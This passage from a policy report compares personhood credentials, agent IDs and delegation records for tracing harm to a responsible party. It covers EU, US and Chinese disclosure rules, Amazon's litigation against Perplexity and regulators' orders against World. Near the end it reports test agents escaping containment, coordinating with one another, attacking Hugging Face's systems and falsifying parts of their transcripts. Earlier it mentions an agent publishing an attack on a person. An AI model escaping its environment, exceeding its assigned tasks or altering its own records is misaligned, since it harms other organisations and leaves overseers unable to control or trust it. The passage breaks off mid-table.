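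The same paper proposes agent channels, which are separate ways for software to access a service. A hotel could offer agents a channel with a simpler interface, faster responses and higher limits, and require an ID to use it. When Chan and colleagues wrote the paper, agents often struggled with pages designed for people, so a simpler interface would have been a strong attraction. They warned that this advantage might not last, because agents could soon learn to use the ordinary pages. Some agents now use those pages well enough to pass for people, so a channel has to offer something more, such as faster service or lower prices.

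### Paying people to enrol

Websites don't normally refuse people for showing a personhood credential, but getting one takes effort, and few people will bother if hardly any websites accept it. Some issuers have tried to solve this problem with cryptocurrency. Adler and colleagues list four proof-of-personhood systems with an associated currency: Idena, Worldcoin, Proof of Humanity and BrightID. They warn that tokens may create complicated financial relationships between issuers and holders.

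Paying people to enrol can attract those who want the payment but not the credential. Suppose Ben enrols to get a token worth $20, but none of the websites he uses accepts the credential. If somebody offers him $5 for the credential, he loses nothing by selling it. If it also gave him free searches and access to concert tickets, he would want more than $5. Adler and colleagues similarly argue that people will be less willing to sell their only credential. Rewards for using a credential therefore discourage selling better than a single payment for enrolling, though they might still not stop Ben from renting it out for a website he never visits.

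Tokens can also affect how carefully an issuer checks applicants. If a token's price rises as enrolment grows, the issuer and other token holders may profit from fake sign-ups as well as genuine ones. Humanity Protocol's token giveaway attracted people who created IDs in bulk.

Other certifiers face similar temptations. Dranove and Jin describe American garages that test cars' exhaust and may pass a failing car because a reputation for easy passes brings in customers. Competition doesn't necessarily help, since customers can look for the most lenient garage. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers of personhood credentials, for privacy and choice, but this could create the same problem because someone who wanted a second credential would look for the issuer with the weakest checks.

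Local authorities deal with lenient garages partly by sending anonymous testers. A website could similarly pay testers to try to enrol twice with each issuer, and stop accepting credentials from any issuer that lets them. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, which would also help users tell whether an issuer had become less trustworthy.

### Issuers that want more places to use their credentials

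World has been trying to give its users more reasons to hold a World ID. In April 2026 it announced new or expanded projects with companies including Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta and Shopify, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*. It also began making the technology open source so that any app could use it. Only around 1.1 million of its nearly 18 million users were in North America. An American website that required an Orb scan would have turned away nearly all its visitors, so most services had good reason to make World ID optional.

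The clearest reward in the announcement was for concertgoers. World's Concert Kit lets artists reserve tickets for verified humans, to make it harder for touts to buy them with bots. A personhood credential suits this purpose because tickets are scarce, fans have a reason to enrol, and the seller can limit purchases per person. But a tout who expected to make $100 from a ticket could still afford a credential at the $30 price reported in 2023, and could reuse it for the next concert.

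Some platforms are willing to reward verification. Tinder lets users show that a real person is behind a profile, and Zoom puts a badge beside verified participants. But neither Axios nor Nusca (2026), in the later *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, says how many people used these features or whether fraud fell, so their coverage doesn't show whether the rewards work.

Nusca reports that Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck are adopting World's technology, and that financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff. An employee may find it hard to refuse a scan their employer has arranged, even if the firm describes it as voluntary. High enrolment in such an office would be weak evidence that staff wanted the credential.

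### Services that ask for too much

Each company that uses World ID decides which of World's three levels of proof to require. A company may ask for more proof than it needs because its users bear most of the burden. A dating app that requires an Orb scan when a selfie would do may get fewer fake profiles, but its users have to find an Orb. Adler and colleagues warn that services may choose which issuers to accept based on their own interests rather than their users'.

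Competition partly limits this. An online shop that asks for too much may lose customers to another shop, as the SheerID survey suggests. An employer or a dominant social network faces less of this pressure because it is much harder to leave.

Even an optional credential can become hard to refuse. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, argues that people with good credit scores or clean medical records will reveal them to get better treatment. Others then have to reveal their own scores and records or let people assume the worst, so their disclosure is partly coerced even though it looks voluntary.

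The same thing could happen with personhood credentials. Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, of which 900 belong to people and 100 to bots. Then 800 of the people get credentials, and the forum puts a badge beside their names. Of the 200 accounts without a badge, half are now bots, compared with one in ten before. The other 100 belong to people who have done nothing differently, but readers now have much more reason to distrust them.

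The forum could reduce this pressure by not showing badges. It could still use credentials privately, perhaps by letting verified members post more often. Readers would then see the same mixture of 900 people and 100 bots as before, although the bots would have fewer chances to post.

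## What the law requires and whom it can reach across borders

Some laws require AI agents to disclose what they are, even when disclosure brings no benefit. Most protect people who are talking to an AI or looking at something it made, so they do little to help a website identify which agent is loading its pages. The law has affected personhood credentials mainly through orders against one issuer, World.

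### What Europe requires of agents

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its most important requirement for agents is that providers must design any AI system that deals directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name.

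The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require more of agents, which must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". If Tripbot emailed the hotel's receptionist, it would have to say that it was an AI acting for Ana, which would give the hotel more information than the travel company's signature does.

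The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Article 50 itself requires only that people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of answers to common questions, describes the duty just as narrowly. A provider whose agent didn't name its principal could therefore argue that it had complied with the law.

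The duty also depends on whether the agent is dealing with a person. Tripbot could search the hotel's website without disclosing anything, because the guidelines exclude exchanges between machines that no person is meant to see. If a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will meet people, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them. A sentence such as "I am an AI assistant" would be enough in most cases, although a dishonest operator can leave it out. A signed web request wouldn't be enough by itself, because people can't see it. The guidelines mention verifiable credentials as one way for an agent to disclose its identity, but don't require them.

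The MJ Rathbun case shows how much these rules leave unresolved. Free and open-source AI systems still have to comply with Article 50, but open-source components that aren't complete AI systems don't. When a user assembles an agent from free software and several companies' models, it may be hard to determine who the provider is. The Act's duties for deployers don't cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and Rathbun's operator may have been one of them. Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an AI, so only the guidelines' further requirement that the agent name the person behind it would have helped him.

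Article 50 also requires providers to add machine-readable marks to text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, so this duty now applies to both old and new systems. The same regulation postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

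National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office usually takes over when the same company or group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover to make it cooperate with an investigation or obey an order. These penalties are a serious threat to a company with European customers but not to an anonymous hobbyist.

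### Disclosure in the United States and China

California passed a bot disclosure law in 2018. As passed, it forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot. Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh wasn't an attempt to sell anything or influence a vote, so the law probably would not have covered it.

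DiResta found no reported case of anyone enforcing the law. She points out that it puts the duty on the bot's operator, not the platform. An operator who ignores the duty is likely to be hard to find, and the platform, which is easy to find, has no duty to look for such operators. A newer California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, avoids this problem by placing duties on the company that offers the chatbot and letting injured users sue it.

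Federal enforcement has been uneven. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, adopted a rule in 2024 against AI-generated reviews attributed to people who don't exist. It also banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that allegedly let users produce fake reviews in bulk. According to DiResta, the agency retreated from the Rytr action after the administration changed in 2025.

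China's rules on labelling AI-made content took effect in September 2025. Services that generate content must add a visible label and put a hidden one, which includes the service's name or code, in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn readers when they find one, and users must declare AI-made content when they post it. A user can ask for content without the visible label, but the service must then keep a log for at least six months. An investigator who found such content might therefore be able to trace it to the service through the hidden label, and to the user through the log.

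| Rule | Who must disclose | Who receives the disclosure | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, dealing with people | Provider | Anyone dealing directly with the AI | The AI as an AI and, under the guidelines, its principal |
| EU, deepfakes and some published text | Deployer | Readers, viewers and listeners | The content as made or altered by AI |
| California, 2018 | The person using the bot | The person the bot is trying to influence | The bot as a bot |
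| China, labelling rules | The AI service, platforms and users who post | Readers and viewers, and platforms that check the metadata | The content as AI-made and, in the metadata, the service |

None of these rules requires an agent to carry a lasting identifier, so a website that banned an agent couldn't use the disclosure to recognise it when it came back.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

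A website can write its own disclosure rule into its terms of use and ask a court to enforce it. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in the User-Agent string, and bar them from the parts of its site behind a login, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon refused permission before Comet's release, and that Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

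Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains, the court thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if Amazon's customers had given theirs.

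The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges concluded that Perplexity didn't "access" Amazon's computers in the sense the hacking law requires, so Amazon was unlikely to win on that claim. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision for treating the assistant as a tool the user operates. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

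The ruling concerned one kind of claim at an early stage of a case that continues, so it doesn't establish a general right for agents to go unidentified. But its reasoning affects who is responsible for what an agent does. If the user is the one visiting the site, a website with a complaint might have to pursue the user rather than the company that made the software. Amazon can do this easily because the assistant logs in to a customer's account, but a forum that lets anyone post without an account wouldn't know whom to pursue.

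Amazon has since changed its approach. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes an amended complaint of 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers. A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so Amazon may find it easier to show that its customers broke its terms than that Perplexity did.

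Amazon also began to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September. Amazon said Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had accepted. Amazon could evidently recognise Muse even if the agent didn't identify itself, and it didn't wait for a court ruling before blocking it.

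An Amazon spokesperson said that agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. Operating openly would have made Perplexity's assistant easier to block. A legal duty to identify agents would therefore give websites more control over them, and could help a dominant retailer keep out competing shopping services. A legislature that imposed such a duty would have to decide whether websites could refuse an agent that identifies itself for any reason they chose.

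US federal work on agent identity has so far focused on technical standards. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could identify and authorise their AI agents using standards such as OAuth. Such guidance can help companies agree on a common method, but it doesn't oblige anyone to adopt one.

### Orders against World

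Data-protection law gives governments more direct power over personhood credentials, because an issuer that scans people's bodies collects especially sensitive data. The table lists six orders against World or the companies behind it, as originally issued.

| Authority | Announced | Main legal ground | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's data protection agency | March 2024 | Urgent powers under EU data-protection law, after complaints about poor information, scans of minors and difficulty withdrawing consent | Stop collecting data in Spain for up to three months and block the data already collected |
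| Bavaria's data protection authority, Germany | December 2024 | EU rules on erasure and consent | Provide a proper way to delete data, and delete some data collected without a sufficient legal basis |
| Brazil's data protection authority | January 2025 | Payment could prevent consent from being free | Stop paying people for iris scans |
| Kenya's High Court | May 2025 | No adequate impact assessment, and consent obtained through payment | Delete Kenyans' biometric data within seven days |
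| The Philippines' privacy commission | October 2025 | Payment undermined consent | Stop processing personal data |
| Thailand's data protection committee | November 2025 | Collection of iris data in exchange for cryptocurrency | Stop scanning and delete about 1.2 million people's iris data |

In June 2024 World agreed to extend its pause in Spain while the Bavarian authority completed its investigation. That authority leads the case for the EU because World's European subsidiary is in Bavaria. World appealed against the Bavarian order. In Brazil, the regulator rejected World's appeal in February 2025.

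Payment is an issue in four of the six orders. Regulators doubted that people who needed the money had consented freely. An issuer that didn't pay people would avoid this objection, but it would have to give them another reason to enrol.

Erasure is harder to reconcile with a personhood credential. Suppose Ana enrols with an iris scan, is banned from the forum and then asks the issuer to erase everything derived from her iris. If the issuer complies, it can no longer recognise her when she returns for a new credential. It could cancel her old credential when it erases the data, so that she never has two that work, but the new one might produce a new tag and let her escape the forum's ban. If the issuer keeps enough data to prevent this, it has to persuade a regulator that the data no longer identify her or that it has a legal basis for keeping them.

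Regulators can enforce a ban on scanning fairly easily because Orbs and their staff are in the country. The ban doesn't by itself stop a local website from accepting a World ID obtained abroad, and residents may be able to enrol while travelling.

### Which companies a government can reach

A government that can't find an agent's operator may still act through a company that the operator depends on. Some of these companies know who their customer is, while others can only block an activity. For example, content delivery networks such as Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for other businesses, can block an agent across thousands of sites without knowing who runs it.

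| Company | What a government could get from it | What it can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Credential issuer | Refusal to enrol somebody or renew a credential | Rented credentials and issuers abroad |
| Model developer | Safeguards, and action against customers who use its servers | Copies of models that people have downloaded |
| Deployer | The end of a session and the name on the account | Self-run agents |
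| Content delivery network | Refusal of an agent by many websites | Agents that pass for people, and websites that don't use it |
| Payment firm | A frozen payment and the name on the account | Harm that involves no payment, and some cryptocurrency transfers |
| App store | Removal of an app | Software from elsewhere |

Model developers are few and well known, but Europe's disclosure duty doesn't cover general-purpose models as such. The European Commission only encourages their developers to help. More general laws can still reach these developers. Blycha and colleagues cite a suit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. California didn't need an agent ID to know whom to sue, but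 it would have had a much harder time if the attacks had come from copies of a downloadable model on strangers' computers.

Deployers can also be liable under ordinary law. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The passenger knew which airline's website he was using, so he could hold the company responsible without identifying the software.

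China's labelling rules also require app stores to ask, before listing an app, whether it generates content with AI, and to check the developer's labelling materials. This puts pressure on developers who need a store's approval, but it has less effect on software like OpenClaw, which people can get without an app store.

Payment firms are probably best placed to act against fraud, though they can't help with a blog post like Rathbun's. They usually have to verify their customers and can sometimes stop a payment.

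### A fraud across three countries

Suppose Max lives in country A. He downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and uses it to run an agent on a rented server in country B. The agent poses as a landlord on a property website in country C, an EU member state, where Clara sends it a €2,000 deposit for a flat that doesn't exist.

Max has probably broken the European disclosure rule, since the agent didn't tell Clara that it was an AI. He might count as both its provider and its deployer, because he assembled it himself and used it to make money. The rule can also apply to people outside the EU who aim their systems at people inside it. But an authority in C would have to identify Max before it could fine him, and it would probably need A's help to collect the fine. Someone willing to risk prison for fraud also won't be very worried about a fine for failing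 to disclose an AI.

The authority could demand little from the other companies under that rule. The model's developer has no Article 50 duty for the model alone. The server company probably isn't a deployer, because it doesn't decide how Max uses the AI.

Agent identification would add little here. Max never applied to a register, so he can't be removed from one. Even if the property website required agents to show an ID, his agent could keep pretending to be human. A law in C could require the website to check for IDs more carefully but couldn't force Max's agent to carry one.

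If the website had required a personhood credential, it could ban the tag that Max's agent used, and he would need somebody else's credential to open another account. The website could do this without help from A or B. But the ban would apply only to that site, and Clara wouldn't learn his name from it. Even if courts ordered the website and the issuer to hand over their records, a well-designed scheme would keep him anonymous.

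The police would do better to trace the server and the payments for it. The server company may have Max's payment details and the network address he logged in from. If B is also in the EU, prosecutors in C can order the company directly to hand over customer data, under EU rules on electronic evidence that have applied since August 2026. If B is outside the EU, they may have to ask its government for the data, which can take months and may end in refusal. The server company could also shut the agent down, but Max could copy it to another server the same day.

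Clara's bank could meanwhile try to recall the payment and find out who received it. This may lead to Max or to someone who rented him an account. If Max had used a commercial agent like Tripbot, C's authorities could have asked the travel company for the account behind the session. He avoided this, and most of the duties that the law places on AI companies, by running the agent himself.

### Accepting credentials from other countries

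Tracing an agent across borders would be easier if countries recognised one another's credentials. The EU has begun to do this for legal identity. Member states must accept one another's officially notified digital IDs for many public services, and each is due to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The European Commission suggests that these wallets, and a proposed version for businesses, could store signed statements about an agent's identity and what it may do. A hotel in Lisbon could then check that a travel company in Finland was responsible for Tripbot without a separate arrangement with that company.

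Websites can also choose to accept a foreign issuer without any treaty. For a personhood credential, this means trusting the issuer to grant only one credential per real person. A state that wanted to influence a debate abroad could issue 500,000 credentials to people who don't exist. Each would produce a valid proof, so a foreign forum couldn't tell accounts opened with them from those of real citizens. The forum could stop accepting that state's credentials, but this would exclude the real citizens too.

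Registers of agents could have a similar problem. Some countries register ships from anywhere with few checks, and a country could do the same for AI agents in return for a fee. But a website that stopped accepting such a register would do less harm than one that stopped accepting a country's personhood credentials, because an honest operator could register its agent elsewhere more easily than a person could change nationality.

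### When a state withholds a credential

A government can also refuse to issue a credential to someone it wants to silence. Private issuers don't always offer a way around this, because many rely on state documents to establish who is real, as DiResta notes. If Ana's government denied her a passport, she couldn't get any credential that required one.

The scheme's privacy would give her some protection after she enrolled. If the issuer kept no record linking her to her public key, the government couldn't pick out her credential and cancel it. But if the credential expired and she had to show her passport to renew it, the government could refuse her then. A short expiry period gives a hostile government more opportunities to exclude its critics.

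A state-issued credential may also provide less anonymity than it appears to. In July 2025 China introduced an officially voluntary national service that gives people a number to use on websites in place of their name. Websites don't need to see the person's identity documents, but the state checks them before issuing the number. The police could therefore know who criticised the government under such a number, even if other users did not.

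Ana would be safer with an issuer outside her government's control, perhaps one that used biometrics or vouching. But her government could ban the scanners or block the issuer's app. It might cite data protection, and outsiders might struggle to tell whether it was protecting people from a careless company or removing the last alternative to its own credential. Courts and regulators that stop an issuer for good reasons can also leave her without that alternative. They could reduce the harm by letting the issuer resume once it had corrected specific faults. Brazil's order allowed this in principle, because it banned payment for scans but not the scans themselves.

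## Which scheme leads from a harmful act to a responsible party

The importance of the four tasks (counting, attributing, stopping and redress) varies from case to case. An agency that receives millions of fake comments mainly needs to count people, while someone defamed by an AI agent needs the name of whoever is responsible. Nobody in the three real incidents and one imagined fraud discussed here was using a personhood credential, an agent ID or a delegation record, so this section compares what each could have contributed if services had required it.

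### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. Adler and colleagues attribute the nearly 18 million fake comments to bots. New York Attorney General Letitia James counted about as many fakes among the more than 22 million comments (Arbel, 2021), but her investigation showed that bots submitted only some of them.

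The broadband industry paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million fake comments. Internet providers hired "lead generators", marketing firms that collect people's contact details, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). The comments used the names and personal information of real people who had not consented, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*. James said the firms had lured people to their websites with freebies and then fabricated responses in their names, WBFO (2021) reported. One college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million fake comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The rest, fewer than two million, came from unknown sources, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*

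A personhood credential would have worked best against the student. If the FCC had accepted three issuers and one comment per credential, the student could have submitted only three comments with their own credentials.

The paid campaign would have been harder to stop. The industry group behind it spent $4.2 million on the firms it hired, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021). That is about 49 cents per fake comment. Buying a credential for each comment at the $30 price reported in 2023 would have cost $255 million. But the firms had already persuaded people to hand over personal details in exchange for something free, and might have persuaded some of them to approve a credential proof too. Because a credential contains no name, its holder could also have signed a comment with somebody else's name, though only once per credential.

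An agent ID would have added little, because the student had no reason to attach one and the marketing firms submitted comments under human names. A delegation record would have helped with consent, because the FCC could have refused any comment sent on Ana's behalf unless she had signed a grant for it. But one person can sign grants from many accounts, so the FCC would have needed personhood credentials too.

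None of the three designs would have shown who paid for the campaign. James's office traced the money to the industry, but found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew about the fraud. It also fined companies, but its report came out in May 2021, more than three years after the FCC voted for repeal, so the fines could not affect the decision. A limit on comments per person would have applied before the vote.

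### MJ Rathbun's hidden operator

The Rathbun case involved only one agent, so counting hardly mattered. Everyone could see which account had published the attack on Scott Shambaugh, but he had no link from the account to its operator, who, as DiResta puts it, "was hidden and never had to take responsibility".

If GitHub and the blog's host had required a personhood credential, each could have banned the operator from its own site, but neither could have told Shambaugh whom to sue.

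An agent ID could have confirmed that the same software submitted the code and wrote the post. It would have led to the operator only if somebody had recorded who that was. Rathbun had no deployer, but the companies that supplied its models may have had the operator's account or payment details. If the ID had named those companies, a court would have known where to send an order.

A delegation record would instead have helped establish whether the operator had wanted the attack. A grant covering only code submissions would have shown that the agent had exceeded its authority, and a signed approval of the post would have shown that the operator had read it. A general permission to publish would not have settled the question. The operator would also have kept any such record on their own machine and had little reason to hand over an incriminating one.

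Even a complete record might not have shown who was to blame. DiResta asks who is responsible when an agent causes harm or does something its principal didn't expect, and leaves the question open. A court might still find an operator careless for barely supervising an agent, and the grant would help the court judge how careless.

### Scam calls through several companies

Agent IDs are most useful in the telephone fraud that Chan and colleagues imagine, where the links between sub-agents' IDs lead back to one user's agent. Suppose there are 12 sub-agents, four at each of three deployers, and each makes 50 calls. The 600 calls would look like the work of 12 unrelated agents if the IDs weren't linked. The links would show which deployer ran the original agent, so the police could get a warrant for its records and find the user's account.

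If one deployer failed to pass on the link, four sub-agents would seem unconnected, but the police could still follow the links from the other eight. The top of the chain is more vulnerable, because if the user ran the original agent on a private computer, all 12 links would lead to an agent that no company had a record of. A phone company that wanted to prevent this would have to check where the original agent's ID came from as well as the sub-agents' IDs.

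If the phone company required every agent to carry its user's personhood credential, all 12 sub-agents would have the same tag, and the company could block them together without waiting for the police or the deployers. But the police couldn't learn the user's name from the tag, and another phone company wouldn't recognise it.

A delegation record would make it harder for the user to claim that the agent had started making calls by itself. It probably wouldn't prove fraud, because a swindler would authorise "customer calls", not a scam. The victims would still have to recover their money, which might have gone to an account the user had rented from somebody else.

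### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the first days after the intrusion, nobody knew whose agents they were, but California knew by the time it sued OpenAI in November.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but said the company didn't know which model was behind it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day without realising that its own agents were responsible. It made the connection on 20 July, when it asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in an internal investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The Record's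 *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced its role the next day. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general stress that OpenAI discovered its role only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

If every request had carried a genuine agent ID, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI at once. But agents that have left their test environment may also send requests without their IDs. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to attach the IDs at a point in its network that the agents couldn't bypass, and it could have blocked the agents there instead.

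Hugging Face stopped the attack without needing to attribute it. By the time it disclosed the attack, it had removed the intruders and replaced the affected credentials.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later sent investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Instance IDs might have made the agents easier to count. A personhood credential would have been irrelevant, because the principal was a company and no person had been posing as many people.

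A delegation record would have confirmed that nobody had ordered the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined in even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A record of an agent's permissions and actions is therefore reliable only if the agent can't alter it.

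Someone may still be responsible for an attack that nobody ordered. California's case depends on how OpenAI tested its models, not on what it told them to do. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. If courts excused companies whenever their agents exceeded their written authority, companies could protect themselves by giving their agents little authority on paper and supervising them poorly.

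The state alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, and asks the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The court has not yet ruled on the claims. Civil penalties would punish OpenAI but wouldn't compensate Hugging Face.

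The state also lacks some of the evidence it wants, even though it knows which company is responsible. According to CyberScoop, the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An investigator can use an agent ID to find out which company to ask for records, but the ID doesn't force the company to hand them over.

### Anonymity and liability

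An injured person has more trouble identifying the responsible party when that party is an individual with a personhood credential, as Adler and colleagues concede in a footnote. Many legal scholars propose making people liable for some of the harm their agents cause, but a victim can sue an agent's principal only if that principal is identifiable. A personhood credential alone doesn't make the principal identifiable, and its privacy protects swindlers from their victims as well as dissidents from the government.

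Adler and colleagues reply that a service can discourage harm without naming anyone. They imagine a company called Likeness Labs that lets influencers create video avatars of themselves or of fictional characters. Some users make avatars of other people for extortion or political manipulation, and return with new accounts after the company suspends them. With personhood credentials, the company could limit how many avatars each person makes and keep out anyone it has suspended. Adler and colleagues expect that fewer people would attempt such impersonations if they knew they could be kept out.

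This is a prediction, and its accuracy would depend on what people had to lose. An influencer who earns a living from avatars would fear suspension much more than an extortionist who needed the service only once. Someone whose face had already appeared in an extortion video could get the avatar removed but would have nobody to sue.

A service could offer some redress by collecting money in advance. If TradeHub held a €100 deposit from each anonymous principal, it could pay a cheated buyer without finding out who the seller was. But €100 wouldn't cover a €2,000 fraud, and a larger deposit would exclude many honest sellers.

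### A sealed name that a court can open

A third party could also hold the principal's identity in escrow and release it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. Ana would remain anonymous unless a court decided that somebody had a serious claim against her.

Cryptography could divide the power to reveal Ana's name among several organisations, or trustees. When she registered an agent, her phone would encrypt her name so that at least three of five trustees would have to cooperate to decrypt it. The phone would give the encrypted name to the service, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matched the name her issuer had checked. Without this proof, she could encrypt a false name. If her agent then defrauded somebody, the victim would take the encrypted name to court, and the court would decide whether to order the trustees to decrypt it.

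To limit how much privacy Ana would lose, the sealed data should contain her name but not her secret, *s*, which would expose her accounts at every service. Even her name would connect her to everything she had done through that account, including posts unrelated to the claim.

Honest users would bear most of the risk. If a service had a million users and courts opened ten names a year, it would be storing 999,990 other names that a thief or a government might want. If each trustee independently had a 1% chance of leaking its share in a given year, the chance of at least three of the five leaking that year would be about one in 100,000. But if all five were in one country, its government could change the law and compel them all at once.

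Courts can also make mistakes, and people can misuse them. A company might sue an anonymous critic just to learn the critic's name, then drop the case. A court could reduce this risk by examining the evidence first and letting the critic object anonymously through the service. Neither safeguard would help Ana if her government controlled the courts.

Adding escrow to a personhood credential would also conflict with its definition. Adler and colleagues say that a fully private credential must keep a person's activity unlinkable even if a government forces services to hand over records. An escrowed name would create the link that this requirement is meant to rule out. Their basic requirement, that activity be unlinkable "by default", might leave room for an exception on its own.

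Attaching the sealed name to certain agents instead of to every credential would be less intrusive. Ana could then post on the forum with an ordinary personhood credential, but would need a sealed name before her agent could make large payments or phone strangers. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that it may be appropriate for agent IDs to include a user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company's AI system works with critical infrastructure.

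This compromise would help with the scam calls but probably not with Rathbun, since publishing a blog post isn't usually a high-stakes act. To cover that case, blog hosts would have to require a sealed name from everyone who published through an agent, including whistleblowers. According to DiResta, Shambaugh considered the attack ineffective, partly because he already had a public presence. It would be hard to justify exposing so many writers to some risk of being named because of a case like his, though the argument for requiring names would be stronger if such attacks began to ruin people's lives.

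Escrow also can't reveal more than the issuer knows. An issuer that checks passports could supply a name. One that scans irises without asking for documents might have only an iris code to put in escrow, and a group that relies on vouching might know someone only by a nickname. Courts that wanted names would therefore favour issuers that check state documents, which some people can't get and others have good reason to avoid.

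A sealed name also might not be the culprit's. If a swindler bought a credential for $30, the court would learn the seller's name. The seller might be able to identify the buyer, or might be a poor villager in another country who never knew the buyer's name.

### When an ID names the wrong person

Agent IDs create a similar risk, because a thief can use a stolen ID to make someone else's agent appear responsible for spam or a cyberattack. Chan and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on IDs could accuse innocent users, who may lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong. They recommend that investigators not rely on IDs alone, and that everyone who can see an ID be able to find out whether it has been compromised.

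Anyone who trusted the names on the paid campaign's 8.5 million net neutrality comments would have attributed them to people who had never agreed to send them. A digital signature would make such impersonation harder, but if a thief had the key, it might also make a false accusation against its owner more convincing. Suppose a thief uses Ana's stolen key to authorise an agent that cheats a buyer. The buyer has a valid grant with Ana's signature, and she has to explain why the grant isn't hers.

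Other records can help her do that. The deployer may have logged an unfamiliar network address, or the payment may have gone to an account with no connection to her. Suspending an account by mistake does less damage than naming an innocent person in a lawsuit. A forum could reasonably suspend an agent on the evidence of its ID alone while it investigated, but a court should require more evidence before ordering anyone to pay.

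No one yet knows how often IDs would identify the right person in practice. In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of AI risks with an advisory panel drawn from 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues considered verified identities for agents, IDs for individual instances, and permissions with auditable logs. They concluded that it was "too early to assess" whether these would be effective or practical at scale, and listed cost, integration with existing systems, and resistance to tampering among the difficulties. More companies have since begun to sign agents' requests and record what users authorise, but in August 2026 Reid and colleagues still counted agent identity standards among the gaps.

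The table compares the three designs on each task, assuming services require and check them and nobody has stolen or rented the credential.

| Task | Personhood credential | Agent ID | Delegation record |
|---|---|---|---|
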